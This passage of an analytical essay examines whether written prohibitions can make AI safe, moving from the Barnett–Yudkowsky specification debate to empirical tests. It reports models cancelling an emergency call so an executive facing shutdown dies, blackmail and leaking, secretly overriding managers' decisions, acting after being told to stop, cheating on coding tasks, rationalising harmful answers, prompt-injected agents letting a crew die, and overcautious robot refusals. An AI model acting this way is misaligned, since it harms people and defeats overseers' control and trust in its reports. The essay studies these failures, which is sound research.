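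In *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander considers a related order, to do what people want now, as judged by their present, unaltered brains. He says "maybe" this would work, but people could not be sure they had found every flaw in the order. They would also have to turn it into working code without a live test, because a superintelligence with a faulty goal would try to stop them from correcting that goal. If the order did work, whoever gave it would gain enormous power. Even an AI that understood the order perfectly would not solve that last problem, because that person might really want to rule the world.

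A commenter on the longer essay said that every computer so far has lacked empathy. Loosemore replied that building an AI without trying to give it empathy would be like designing a bridge without materials that could hold a person's weight. Loosemore seemed to think an honest attempt would almost certainly succeed, "assuming the designers knew what empathy was, and knew how to design it". Yudkowsky and Bensinger doubt that assumption.

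So Loosemore doesn't show that the nanny is impossible, because a machine can, without contradicting itself, pursue an objective that ignores its makers' intentions. But engineers don't have to build an intelligent machine that way, so people who tell these stories need a reason to expect one. For years they had a good one, since nobody could express "do what we mean" in a form a computer could use.

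### What language models changed

Language models weakened that reason. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed one part of the problem to be easier than MIRI had suggested. The argument depends on keeping three abilities apart:

- *Understanding* what people value. A machine could have this understanding and lie about it or say nothing.
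- *Specifying* what people value, which means providing a function that people can consult and that gives the value of any outcome.
- *Caring* about what people value, which means acting to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett's claim is about specifying what people want. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people intend, even when their literal words would allow something else. Barnett therefore expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the answers in place of the function that nobody could write by hand. Such a model would presumably object to the plan in Russell's example that leaves people childless, even though nobody had listed that plan as forbidden. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people,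 and does not say that GPT-4 cares about them.

Barnett cites a 2017 talk by MIRI researcher Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected specification to be hard. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. He called this a "pretty realistic" fictional portrayal of AI because Mickey's instruction left out the other things he cared about. Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail at a task like this.

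Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they became superintelligent, too late to use that skill to make them safe. In 2010 someone said that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive so early.

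In Bensinger's argument about timing, programmers have to fix the machine's goal before anything can reliably tell them what they want. But GPT-4 could judge everyday outcomes much as people do, and it was far too weak to take over the world. Engineers can consult a model like that while they decide what a more powerful machine should do.

### Was understanding ever the problem?

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks giving a machine accurate beliefs is straightforward in theory, but shaping its preferences is hard. The complexity of people's wishes matters, he argues, because the machine's preferences have to capture all of it, and predicting those wishes well is not enough. Soares, in a passage Barnett quotes,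 also thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and much less in choosing the goal.

Barnett objected that this answered a claim the post had never made. Another participant wrote a summary of the disagreement that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this summary, Yudkowsky's side holds that human values are too complicated for a machine to come to care about them by chance. Barnett's side replies that a very short instruction now points to roughly the right values, because a program can call GPT and ask it what is good.

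Somebody objected that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves any part of the problem. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the decision, can't take in all the details and thinks far more slowly than the machine. A language model built into the machine could use the same information as the rest of the machine, at the same speed.

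That answers the telephone comparison well, but it assumes the machine will act on the model's advice. If the machine instead searches for the plan the model rates highest, the model becomes a proxy that the machine can fool, as Redwood Research's contractors fooled the injury classifier.

Yudkowsky thought language models might let human sentences play a central part in a machine's thinking, which he counted as a small gain. He thought the opacity of deep learning, the method behind these models, outweighed this gain, since people can't easily see why a network does what it does. He also didn't want a model's predictions of how people talk about morality to govern a superintelligence. He preferred to give it values such as having a low impact on the world, which he said were missing from the training data because humans don't have them. Someone pointed out in reply that people do write about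 low impact, so a model can learn the concept. Both points can be right, since people can explain a value they don't hold.

Bensinger asked how skill with language would help in practice. One participant suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary text, which people could read to check what the systems were doing. Bensinger asked whether anybody thought this solved a major part of the problem. In a later reply to Barnett, Bensinger welcomed the clarification that the post was about a tool for judging outcomes, but said MIRI had never considered such a tool an important part of the problem.

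One question in the discussion was harder for Yudkowsky's side. If GPT-4 predicts what people prefer and reliably acts on it, what has anyone observed inside these models that would show it doesn't prefer the same things itself? One participant replied that a language model does nothing close to what happens in a human brain, and probably can't have preferences in a meaningful sense until it is roughly as capable as a person. That is a view about what preferences are, and it leaves open whether a more capable model would share people's preferences.

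Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, gave a more useful answer in the same discussion. He said that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty was always making powerful AIs care *robustly*. By this he meant that the AI has no competing aims, helps people instead of settling for pleasing them, and still cares under much stronger optimisation. He would be more optimistic if developers could build a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. People can test whether a model meets that standard, which they can't do in a dispute about whether it "really" cares.

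### The dispute since 2024

In a note added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky makes the same denial and points out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. He is right about what the essay literally says. But many readers had taken it as a parable about AI, and they weren't careless to do so, since the essay calls the pump a genie and ends with advice about which genies are safe.

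Barnett and Yudkowsky resumed the argument under the essay that October. Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect judge of outcomes would not make the values simpler, and that nobody can connect a judge directly to a machine's preferences. The judge has to be a physical thing, such as a person who presses a button when the machine does well. A machine that experimented might discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, gets it pressed as well as doing good does. Barnett was more hopeful that people could stay in control of the judging, because checking work tends to be easier than producing it and people can get help from AI tools that have no goals of their own.

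Other participants asked what the complexity of human values adds to the argument. In one reconstruction, people don't know how to steer the process that gives a machine its goals, and an unguided process tends to produce simple goals, so the machine is unlikely to end up with values as complicated as ours. A critic replied that the argument hardly needs complexity. If a goal takes *N* bits to write down, there are 2^*N* possible goals of that length, and an unguided process has one chance in 2^*N* of hitting the right one, or about one in 10^30 for a goal of only 100 bits.

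The critic added that this isn't how things have gone, because developers now train machines to compute very complicated functions, including value judgements that would have looked like magic in 2007. In the critic's view, any remaining difficulty is in getting such a function to serve as the machine's own values. The reply was "Right, that is the problem," with the remark that nobody in the discussion seemed to think otherwise.

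LessWrong members also reviewed Barnett's post in a vote on the forum's 2023 writing that ended in early 2025. Seth Herd nominated it somewhat reluctantly and called it extremely important but poorly executed, because the discussion had made so little progress on why some researchers find alignment hard and others find it fairly easy. Another reviewer thought that many people, not just those at MIRI, had changed their minds. In this reviewer's account, they believed in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone first, but by 2023 a language model could do it approximately "without causing human extinction (yet)". Barnett looked back on the post after a year and regretted some careless wording, but stood by the main point that language models usually do what their users mean.

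By 2026 the leading developers depended on models understanding what instructions meant. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are long documents in ordinary prose, and a model that read them too literally would be useless. Both sides accept that current models grasp most of what an order like "cure cancer without killing anyone" leaves unsaid. They still disagree about whether models, especially much more powerful ones, will act on this understanding.

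*Superintelligence FAQ* explains why good behaviour might not show that an AI has the goal its programmers intended. Suppose people tell an AI of roughly human ability to cure cancer, and it becomes a doctor and starts doing research. Its programmers may have given it the goal they meant. Or it may be doing research only because it isn't yet powerful enough for anything worse to work, or behaving well so that people will trust it with more power. In all three cases it could explain perfectly what the order meant, so asking it would reveal very little about its goal. Researchers can learn more by giving a model a task in which the obvious meaning of the order calls for one action and the score rewards another.

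## Do current models obey when told not to harm people?

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in simulated jobs where behaving well means giving up a goal or a better score. In some of these tests, a person can die. When a model does harm, its instructions may have left out something people care about, as in Russell's story, or they may have conflicted. The model may also have broken a clear rule. The thought experiments describe only incomplete instructions. Better wording might fix those, but it would do little about a model that understands a rule and breaks it.

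### The trapped executive

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*, its term for a model pursuing aims of its own against its instructions. In the most extreme scenario, a model monitors a company's emergency alerts and can cancel any it considers unimportant. Kyle, the executive in charge of shutting the model down, gets trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen. The legal research group LawAI explains that the automatic call to the emergency services has to pass through the model. If the model cancels the call, nobody comes to rescue Kyle and he dies.

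Most of the models cancelled the call, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A commentary published by both Lawfare and LawAI gives percentages for a different scenario, in which a model could leak information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked it in 4 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 6 per cent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked it in 99 or 100 per cent. Those figures don't show how often a model would let somebody die. The commentary concludes that current models have virtually no firm limits when their goals or survival are at stake, which goes too far if some of the models didn't cancel the call.

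The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the models acknowledged ethical violations in their written reasoning and justified them by weighing the stakes. The models behaved ethically once the researchers removed the threats and the conflicts between goals. So the basic test mainly shows how the models acted when they could see what was wrong with their plans but also had a goal to pursue and faced a threat to their continued operation.

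In a separate test, Anthropic put explicit safety instructions in the prompt, and models still blackmailed people in one scenario and left the executive, Kyle, to die in another. They disobeyed a clear rule, although the prompt still contained the conflict that had provoked the behaviour. The wording of such a rule matters because a ban on killing might not cover Kyle's death, since the model only prevents his rescue, while a ban on endangering people plainly does.

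Willison called the server-room scenario "particularly contrived". That is a fair objection to using it to estimate how often such deaths would happen, since real offices have telephones and other people in them. But the model could easily have behaved well by leaving the alert alone.

### Warnings, threats and a ranking of goals

Independent researchers later copied Anthropic's published code and reran the blackmail, leaking and server-room scenarios on five newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 4.1. They compared five kinds of prompt:

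- the original text;
- the original with several warnings not to harm humans;
- a statement that this was an evaluation, which the model had to acknowledge before answering;
- warnings not to harm humans, with a threat of shutdown for harmful behaviour;
- a clear ranking of the model's goals, in three increasingly strict versions.

They also varied the goal in the prompt, which might be to serve American interests, promote individual autonomy or do nothing in particular. They tested each model 10 times on every combination of prompt, scenario and goal.

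Warnings and threats did little. The ranking of goals, based loosely on Asimov's Three Laws, worked better, and it worked better the more specific it was. The researchers concluded that conflicting goals in the prompt caused much of the harmful behaviour. In simpler scenarios without such a conflict, models had always accepted being shut down.

Conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 behaved well in every run, including those with the original conflicting prompt. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which the researchers considered about as capable, behaved worst. It treated the scenarios as puzzles and always tried to justify the harmful action. All three models had the same instructions, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

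After reading Gemini's reasoning, the researchers added instructions against this kind of rationalising to the strictest ranking, and Gemini's rate of harmful behaviour fell sharply. The programmers in Yudkowsky's thought experiment kept writing patches of this kind. The added instructions worked against excuses the researchers had already seen, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would work against new ones.

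The content of the goal made little difference. That could fit Omohundro's argument that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. But the researchers took it as a sign that models would use whatever goal they had as an excuse, even when the connection was ridiculous. If they are right, these models are quite unlike Russell's climate system, which chooses its plan because the plan serves its goal.

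Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the test most of the time, which may partly explain its perfect record. But recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since models behaved only slightly better when the researchers told them they might be in an evaluation.

### Newer models and harder tests

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect score on the original agentic misalignment test. The improvement came from training rather than a better-worded ban. Anthropic found that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced the rate of misalignment on the test to zero. This was surprising because in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and acts on it with software tools. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs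 also worked well.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and leaking scenarios, but not the lethal one, and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. A model that acted harmfully 5 per cent of the time would still have about a 9 per cent chance of showing no harm in 48 runs, so the result can't rule out a rare failure. According to the paper, a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

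In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such scenarios and tested 14 models on them. They distinguish *harmful compliance*, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts against the user's instructions.

In one simulation, a model working on a research project at an AI company has objected to an experiment, but its managers have decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten did interfere openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. Whether or not the experiment was objectionable, the models that interfered were disobedient, because they knew what the team had decided and overrode it.

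In another simulation, a man closing down his startup asks GPT-5.5 to send investors notices with a misleading figure that leaves out a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent the notices and later removed the payment from a company record. In another run, it sent the notices, then found stronger evidence of fraud and told a lawyer. It then warned investors not to rely on the notices, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

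In both runs, the model had to choose between obeying the user and protecting other people, and it made opposite choices. Many people would approve of the warning to investors, but a model that acts on its own to protect people is interpreting the rule as a duty to prevent harm wherever it finds it. Williamson's humanoids became so oppressive because they interpreted the rule this way, though GPT-5.5 had far less power and, in this case, a better reason to intervene.

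Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models, because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They chose their main examples from runs where the model didn't mention being in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario, more often than any other model.

Giving a model the goal of protecting people doesn't guarantee that it will protect them. In the simulations in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), attackers planted misleading messages in the data the agents read, and the entire crew died in 35 episodes. The operator's instruction to keep the crew alive was explicit, so its wording didn't cause the failure. The agents acted on the attackers' conflicting messages instead.

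### Written rules for robots

Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner required every rule to be written in logic. Language models can process rules in ordinary English, so researchers can now give a robot Asimov's laws more or less as he wrote them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called ASIMOV to test how well this works in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

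Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction, such as to leave a kitchen with the stove on. Many of the situations come from hospital injury reports. The model decides whether the instruction would violate its rules, and the researchers compare its answer with people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) does the same with 51 dilemmas based on works such as *The Terminator*, Asimov's "Runaround" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

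Both teams also ran an adversary mode, in which the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still follow its rules strictly. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people, in per cent. A language model derived the long set of 128 rules from science fiction and then amended them ten times.

| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
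|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 79.4 | 23.3 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 91.0 | 70.9 |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0 | 56.5 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| 128 generated rules | 85.8 | 81.4 | 91.5 | 92.3 |

In normal mode, Asimov's laws did almost as well as a rule set roughly as long as a short novel. On the ASIMOV benchmark, they were also barely better than no rules. Even that small gain may be misleading, because a model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was desirable. Of the rule sets the researchers list, a two-line set built around the idea of a good person had the best normal-mode score on ASIMOV, 88.8 per cent.

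The long set of rules worked much better in adversary mode. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that detailed rules rely less on the model's own view of good and bad. A model can check whether an instruction breaks the rule "Do not exit the fenced area" without knowing why the fence is there. Short rules depend on the model's common sense, so they stop working when somebody tampers with that common sense.

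To write the amendments, a language model looks for a case in which a rule goes wrong, changes the rule to deal with it and repeats the process. One of the generated science-fiction rules banned violence "unless in immediate self-defense", and the fifth amendment closed that loophole. A robot that strictly followed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because cutting a patient is an injury. The amended law requires it to minimise harm instead, which permits the surgery but also turns a restriction into a goal, with the dangers of the curfew and the cameras.

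Patching raised the scores of some rule sets and lowered those of others. Five rounds raised the average ASIMOV score of a set of 32 generated rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Ten rounds lowered the score of the Three Laws from 85.1 to 81.5 per cent in normal mode and from 65.1 to 54.0 per cent in adversary mode.

In the surgery example, the law is incompletely specified because, as written, it forbids something people want. The same problem arose in a live demonstration, when the system objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items. Both errors are overcautious, whereas the machines in the thought experiments do harmful things that the rules permit. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that written rules work only in combination with common sense.

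*SciFi-Benchmark* takes Gemini's choices as evidence for a bolder conclusion, that a machine with broad intelligence will also have common sense, which would make the paperclip story unlikely. People approved of the choices made by machines in the original stories only 21.2 per cent of the time, and Gemini did far better. It also rejected the plans that would turn humans into paperclips.

That doesn't follow, because Gemini only had to label descriptions of actions as good or bad, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect a superintelligent machine to be able to do. The researchers also acknowledge that the model already knew the stories, and they counted only the answers on which all three of their human labellers agreed.

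A model's labelling of an action as unethical is also weak evidence that it will avoid that action. DLA Piper describes models in Anthropic's 2025 scenarios that acknowledged in their reasoning that their plans were unethical and went ahead anyway.

A newer version of the robot benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing actions. It gave models explicit physical limits. In one example, a robot could lift up to 10 kilograms with each arm, had to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and couldn't lift anything heavier. The models then had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. They broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

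These rules were clear and nothing in the prompt conflicted with them, but the models more likely broke them through lack of skill than through disobedience. The largest versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average, but models did worse when they had to judge danger from images or video. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 more examples, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models tested.

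Some rules for robots avoid most of the difficulty of defining harm. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that Google's newer model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it only when the area is clear. The model has to detect people to do this, but it doesn't have to predict whether anyone would get hurt. Google has also introduced a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot and asks a human when it is uncertain, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

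*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent language models control of robot arms and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. A refusal here means that what the model learned about harm in training overrode the user's order. The order itself describes the harm, which makes this case easier than Russell's, where nobody ordered the climate system to end human births.

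### Rules against cheating

Most tasks people give AI don't put lives at risk, so much of the evidence about plain prohibitions concerns cheating. In 2020, DeepMind researchers published a list of examples of *specification gaming*, in which a system gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't want. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the red block upside down instead.

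The specification was incomplete, as in the thought experiments. The designers wanted the robot to stack blocks but rewarded it for height. The robot had no rule against turning the block over and no information about their intent. Language models can usually infer what people want, and people can tell them not to cheat.

In 2025, the independent evaluator METR told models not to cheat on programming tasks, but they still did. The problem has persisted in stronger systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The podcaster Robert Wiblin quotes its finding that agents regularly tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, and that many of these attempts were blatant and intricate. He attributes this to developers training agents to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a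 problem. In other tests, researchers made specification gaming by reasoning models less common without retraining them, but didn't eliminate it.

If Wiblin is right, these models have two specifications, the reward in training and the instruction in the prompt. The reward is incomplete because it favours work that looks finished, whether or not it is. The instruction is clear, but the model breaks it because training rewarded cheating. Adding a ban to the prompt therefore doesn't fix the problem, which is in the reward. The machines in the thought experiments have only one specification, so an earlier reward can't lead them to break a clear instruction.

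In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution. Two of its five rules were never to game an evaluation and never to help anyone cause serious harm. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking these rules.

To test the rule against gaming, the researchers trained the models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. They then tested the models on tasks whose automatic checks contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent after this training. The models that had learned the rule also learned to cheat, but they cheated less than the original model on tasks unlike programming, such as writing a thank-you note for a grader that counts phrases like "grateful".

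That thank-you note may be the closest parallel to Russell's story in these experiments. A model told how the grader counts can fill the note with the right words and get a perfect score, yet produce something nobody would want to receive. The harm is trivial, but the cause is the same, since the score measures only part of what makes a note good.

The rule against harm held no better when training rewarded the models for breaking it. After 60 rounds of training that rewarded answers to certain harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of new requests of the same type, up from 8 per cent. The models that had learned the rule reached 60 per cent, and after 120 rounds they had nearly caught up with the original model. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other requests slowed this change but did not stop it. Giving the models reasons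 for their rules made little difference.

The models that had learned the rule argued that the rules didn't apply before giving 92 per cent of their harmful answers, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34 per cent, and often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Reminding the trained models of their constitution still left their refusal rate far below its earlier level.

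Their excuse resembles that of Scott Alexander's cancer AI, which blames the deaths on a virus. But the cancer AI uses a real ambiguity in the word "kill" that a more careful definition could remove, whereas a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm already covers a shiv. These models had learned from their rewards to give the answer, and they found a reading of the rule that allowed it.

The experiment used a small model and deliberately bad rewards. No responsible developer would set out to reward such answers, but developers can reward cheating by accident. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may have contributed to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

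## Do the stories prove a difficulty or only illustrate one?

People use these stories to support four different claims:

1. A ban on killing doesn't guarantee a good outcome.
2. No short list of bans guarantees one.
3. With the methods engineers have, specifying goals well is hard.
4. Real AI systems will fail in the way the stories describe.

One coherent case is enough to show that a ban on killing doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. Showing that no short list of bans would guarantee one takes a general argument, because nobody can check every list. How hard it is to specify goals depends on how well the available methods work, and whether real systems will fail this way depends on how developers build them. Someone can therefore accept what Russell's story implies about the ban and still reject the prediction about real systems.

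### What a single case can prove

The philosopher John Norton holds that thought experiments are really arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996). If so, the way to judge Russell's climate example is to write out its premises:

1. A ban on killing guarantees a good outcome only if every possible plan that obeys the ban leads to an outcome people would accept.
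2. It is possible to end human births by persuasion alone.
3. A plan that does this kills nobody.
4. People would not accept the outcome.
5. Therefore, a ban on killing does not guarantee a good outcome.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 only spells out what "guarantee" means, but the others are open to doubt. Nobody has shown that a machine could persuade everyone. Someone who thinks that preventing a birth is a kind of killing will say that the plan does kill. Someone who sees nothing wrong with extinction by free choice may accept the outcome.

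These doubts don't show that a ban on killing is enough, because another case can replace Russell's. A machine that locked one innocent person in a comfortable room for life would obey the ban, and prisons show that this is possible. The argument then doesn't depend on superintelligence or mass persuasion. So the claim is true but modest, and few people would deny it after a minute's thought.

The argument is not about what a machine would choose, so concluding that the climate system would pick the childless plan requires the further premise that this plan scores higher than every other plan that obeys the ban.

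The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a thought experiment of this kind a "necessity refuter". It describes a possible case in which something isn't so, which refutes the claim that it must be so. The case can be far-fetched, since a guarantee is supposed to cover far-fetched cases too.

Other thought experiments only illustrate a result established in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Isaac Newton's cannon on a mountaintop, which fires balls further and further until one circles the earth. The picture helps people see why the moon stays in orbit, but calculation gives the same answer without it.

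### Why three failed bans don't show that a fourth will fail

A single story can't refute the claim that some short list of bans would work, because a defender can always propose another list. In Yudkowsky's heroin story, a whole series of patches fails, which is some evidence that the next would fail too, but Yudkowsky chose the patches. At least one short order, to make ten paperclips and leave everything else as usual, may have withstood such counterexamples.

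Three stories about failed bans do not prove that every possible ban would fail, because other bans may not resemble those three. The Roman poet Lucretius made a similar mistake when he argued that space is infinite. He imagined somebody throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. The argument seems to cover every possibility, but it overlooks that a space can be finite and have no edge, as a circle does.

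The general argument has to come from something other than the stories, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about proxies that leave out things people care about. Russell's story then illustrates the theorem, as Newton's cannon illustrates his theory of gravity, and how well it does so depends on how closely it fits the theorem's assumptions.

Every list leaves something out, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this alone doesn't make a specification unsafe. In their test for when it does, every available plan gets two ratings, one by the score the designers wrote down and one by what people actually want. The specification is defective if at least one of the plans with the highest written score is unacceptable to people.

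Two ratings can differ a great deal and still pass this test. If the written score is always twice the human rating plus three, for example, both put the plans in the same order. Failing the test doesn't mean that the machine will do harm, since it might happen to choose the better of two tied plans, or it might not be allowed to carry out the plan it chooses.

Sienicki and Sienicki also prove a limit on the loss from small errors. If the two ratings use the same scale and never differ by more than ε for any plan, the plan with the highest written score is at most 2ε worse for people than the best one available. For example, if no written score is off by more than 5 points, the chosen plan's score can be at most 5 points too high and the best plan's at most 5 points too low, so the chosen plan is at most 10 points worse for people.

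The limit applies only if the error is small for every plan, including the strange ones, so it doesn't refute the idea that a tiny omission can be disastrous. A score that designers have checked against carbon taxes and wind farms may be accurate to within 5 points on those plans but wrong by thousands on the childless plan. An optimiser that searches widely is more likely to reach plans that nobody checked.

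The claim about short lists is therefore plausible only for a machine that searches this widely. Wide search is also among Arbital's preconditions for the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Turning the knobs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intuition pump* in 1980 for a story that produces a strong conviction without giving an argument for it. He was criticising John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand language either. Dennett later explained the term in Brockman (1996), *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*: "They're not arguments, they're stories." He thought many intuition pumps were excellent, and that most of the philosophy people remember consists of them.

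Daniel Dennett took his test for telling good thought experiments from bad ones from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. According to *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, Hofstadter advised treating the story as a tool with many settings and "turn[ing] all the knobs". If the conviction disappears after a change that shouldn't matter, the details were producing it. In the Chinese Room, one knob is the level of description. People who think about the whole system, including the enormous program it would need to hold a conversation, are less sure that nothing in it understands Chinese.

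We can apply the test to Russell's story using the invented scores from earlier, which were 130 for persuading everyone to stay childless, 120 for sedation and 100 for clean energy. The ban on killing stays in place throughout the table.

| Change to the story | Plan the system chooses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Persuade everyone to stay childless | Bad |
| Less power: it can persuade at most half of humanity and sedate nobody | Clean energy | Good |
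| Less time: it has 20 years to reach the goal | Sedation | Bad |
| A chance to object: people vote on the plan before it starts | Clean energy | Good |
| A late chance to object: people vote after the persuasion campaign | Persuade everyone to stay childless | Disputed |

If the reduction is proportional to the number of people persuaded, persuading half of humanity scores only 65. The childless plan beats clean energy only if the system can persuade more than about 77 per cent. A weaker system that could combine plans might still build clean energy and talk some people out of parenthood, so limiting the system's abilities may reduce the harm without removing it.

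A 20-year deadline makes preventing births useless, because most people now alive would outlive it. But the deadline doesn't help humanity, since the system sedates people instead, which works at once.

The vote has the largest effect, but only if it comes before the campaign can change what people want. Readers disagree about whether sincere approval afterwards would make the outcome acceptable.

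The bad ending therefore still happens if the deadline changes, but it depends heavily on the AI having overwhelming power and on nobody having an early veto. The story still works as a counterexample, because a single case is enough to disprove a guarantee. But this dependence matters a great deal for predictions about real AI, which require the bad outcome to occur under the conditions real systems will have.

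Dennett also proposed a rule of thumb that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. He dismissed cases such as a demon that freezes water by smiling at it. Russell's machine breaks no law of nature, but it is very different from any system people have built.

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes wanted her colleagues to use "science fact rather than science fiction", partly because fictional cases tend to leave out the background needed to judge them. This objection applies to Russell's radio example, which leaves open whether the machine suggests smaller families or makes people want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a lack of detail is a reason to describe a case better, not to give up on thought experiments.

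A person who doubts a prediction can also tell a rival story, such as one in which the climate system describes the childless plan to its operators, they are horrified, and it builds wind farms instead. Like a defence lawyer's alternative account of a crime, a rival story only has to be plausible enough to raise a doubt. It shows that the original story can't establish a prediction alone. The original is still a counterexample, because one good ending doesn't show that a ban on killing guarantees good outcomes.

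### Evidence about real systems

The characters in these stories can only write an order and add prohibitions to it. Engineers have other methods, such as training on examples, so the stories can't show how hard it is to specify goals in practice.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examined research literature, a database of cases and interviews with six AI safety researchers, and found strong evidence for specification gaming. It draws on a collection of more than 70 examples. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because hitting targets earned more points than finishing.

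Most of the clear examples come from games and simulations, but a few come from systems in use. In 2019, a specification failure in a healthcare system harmed patients without the system forming any clever plan. The system used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them, and the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

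Hadshar found no catastrophic examples and explains that one may be hard to produce, because the fault would have to be subtle enough for people to use the system in a high-stakes setting, and then lead it far from what they wanted. Another experiment in the review suggests this could happen. When researchers gave agents faulty goals, the more capable agents strayed further from the intended goals, sometimes very suddenly.

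Hadshar's interviews show how much the case for extreme harm depends on reasoning rather than observation. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on penalties for side effects, tentatively put 60 per cent of the weight on conceptual arguments and 40 per cent on examples. An anonymous researcher said the best objection was that people don't usually adopt very expensive policies on evidence this speculative, and accepted that the evidence was weaker. Hadshar interviewed nobody sceptical of the risk, so even people who worried about it recognised that the evidence was limited.

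The review is also more than three years old. It found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face's servers, and researchers have run the tests in which models cheat, blackmail people and let an executive die. These cases give much better evidence that models can break rules, but most don't involve a machine that follows incomplete instructions literally.

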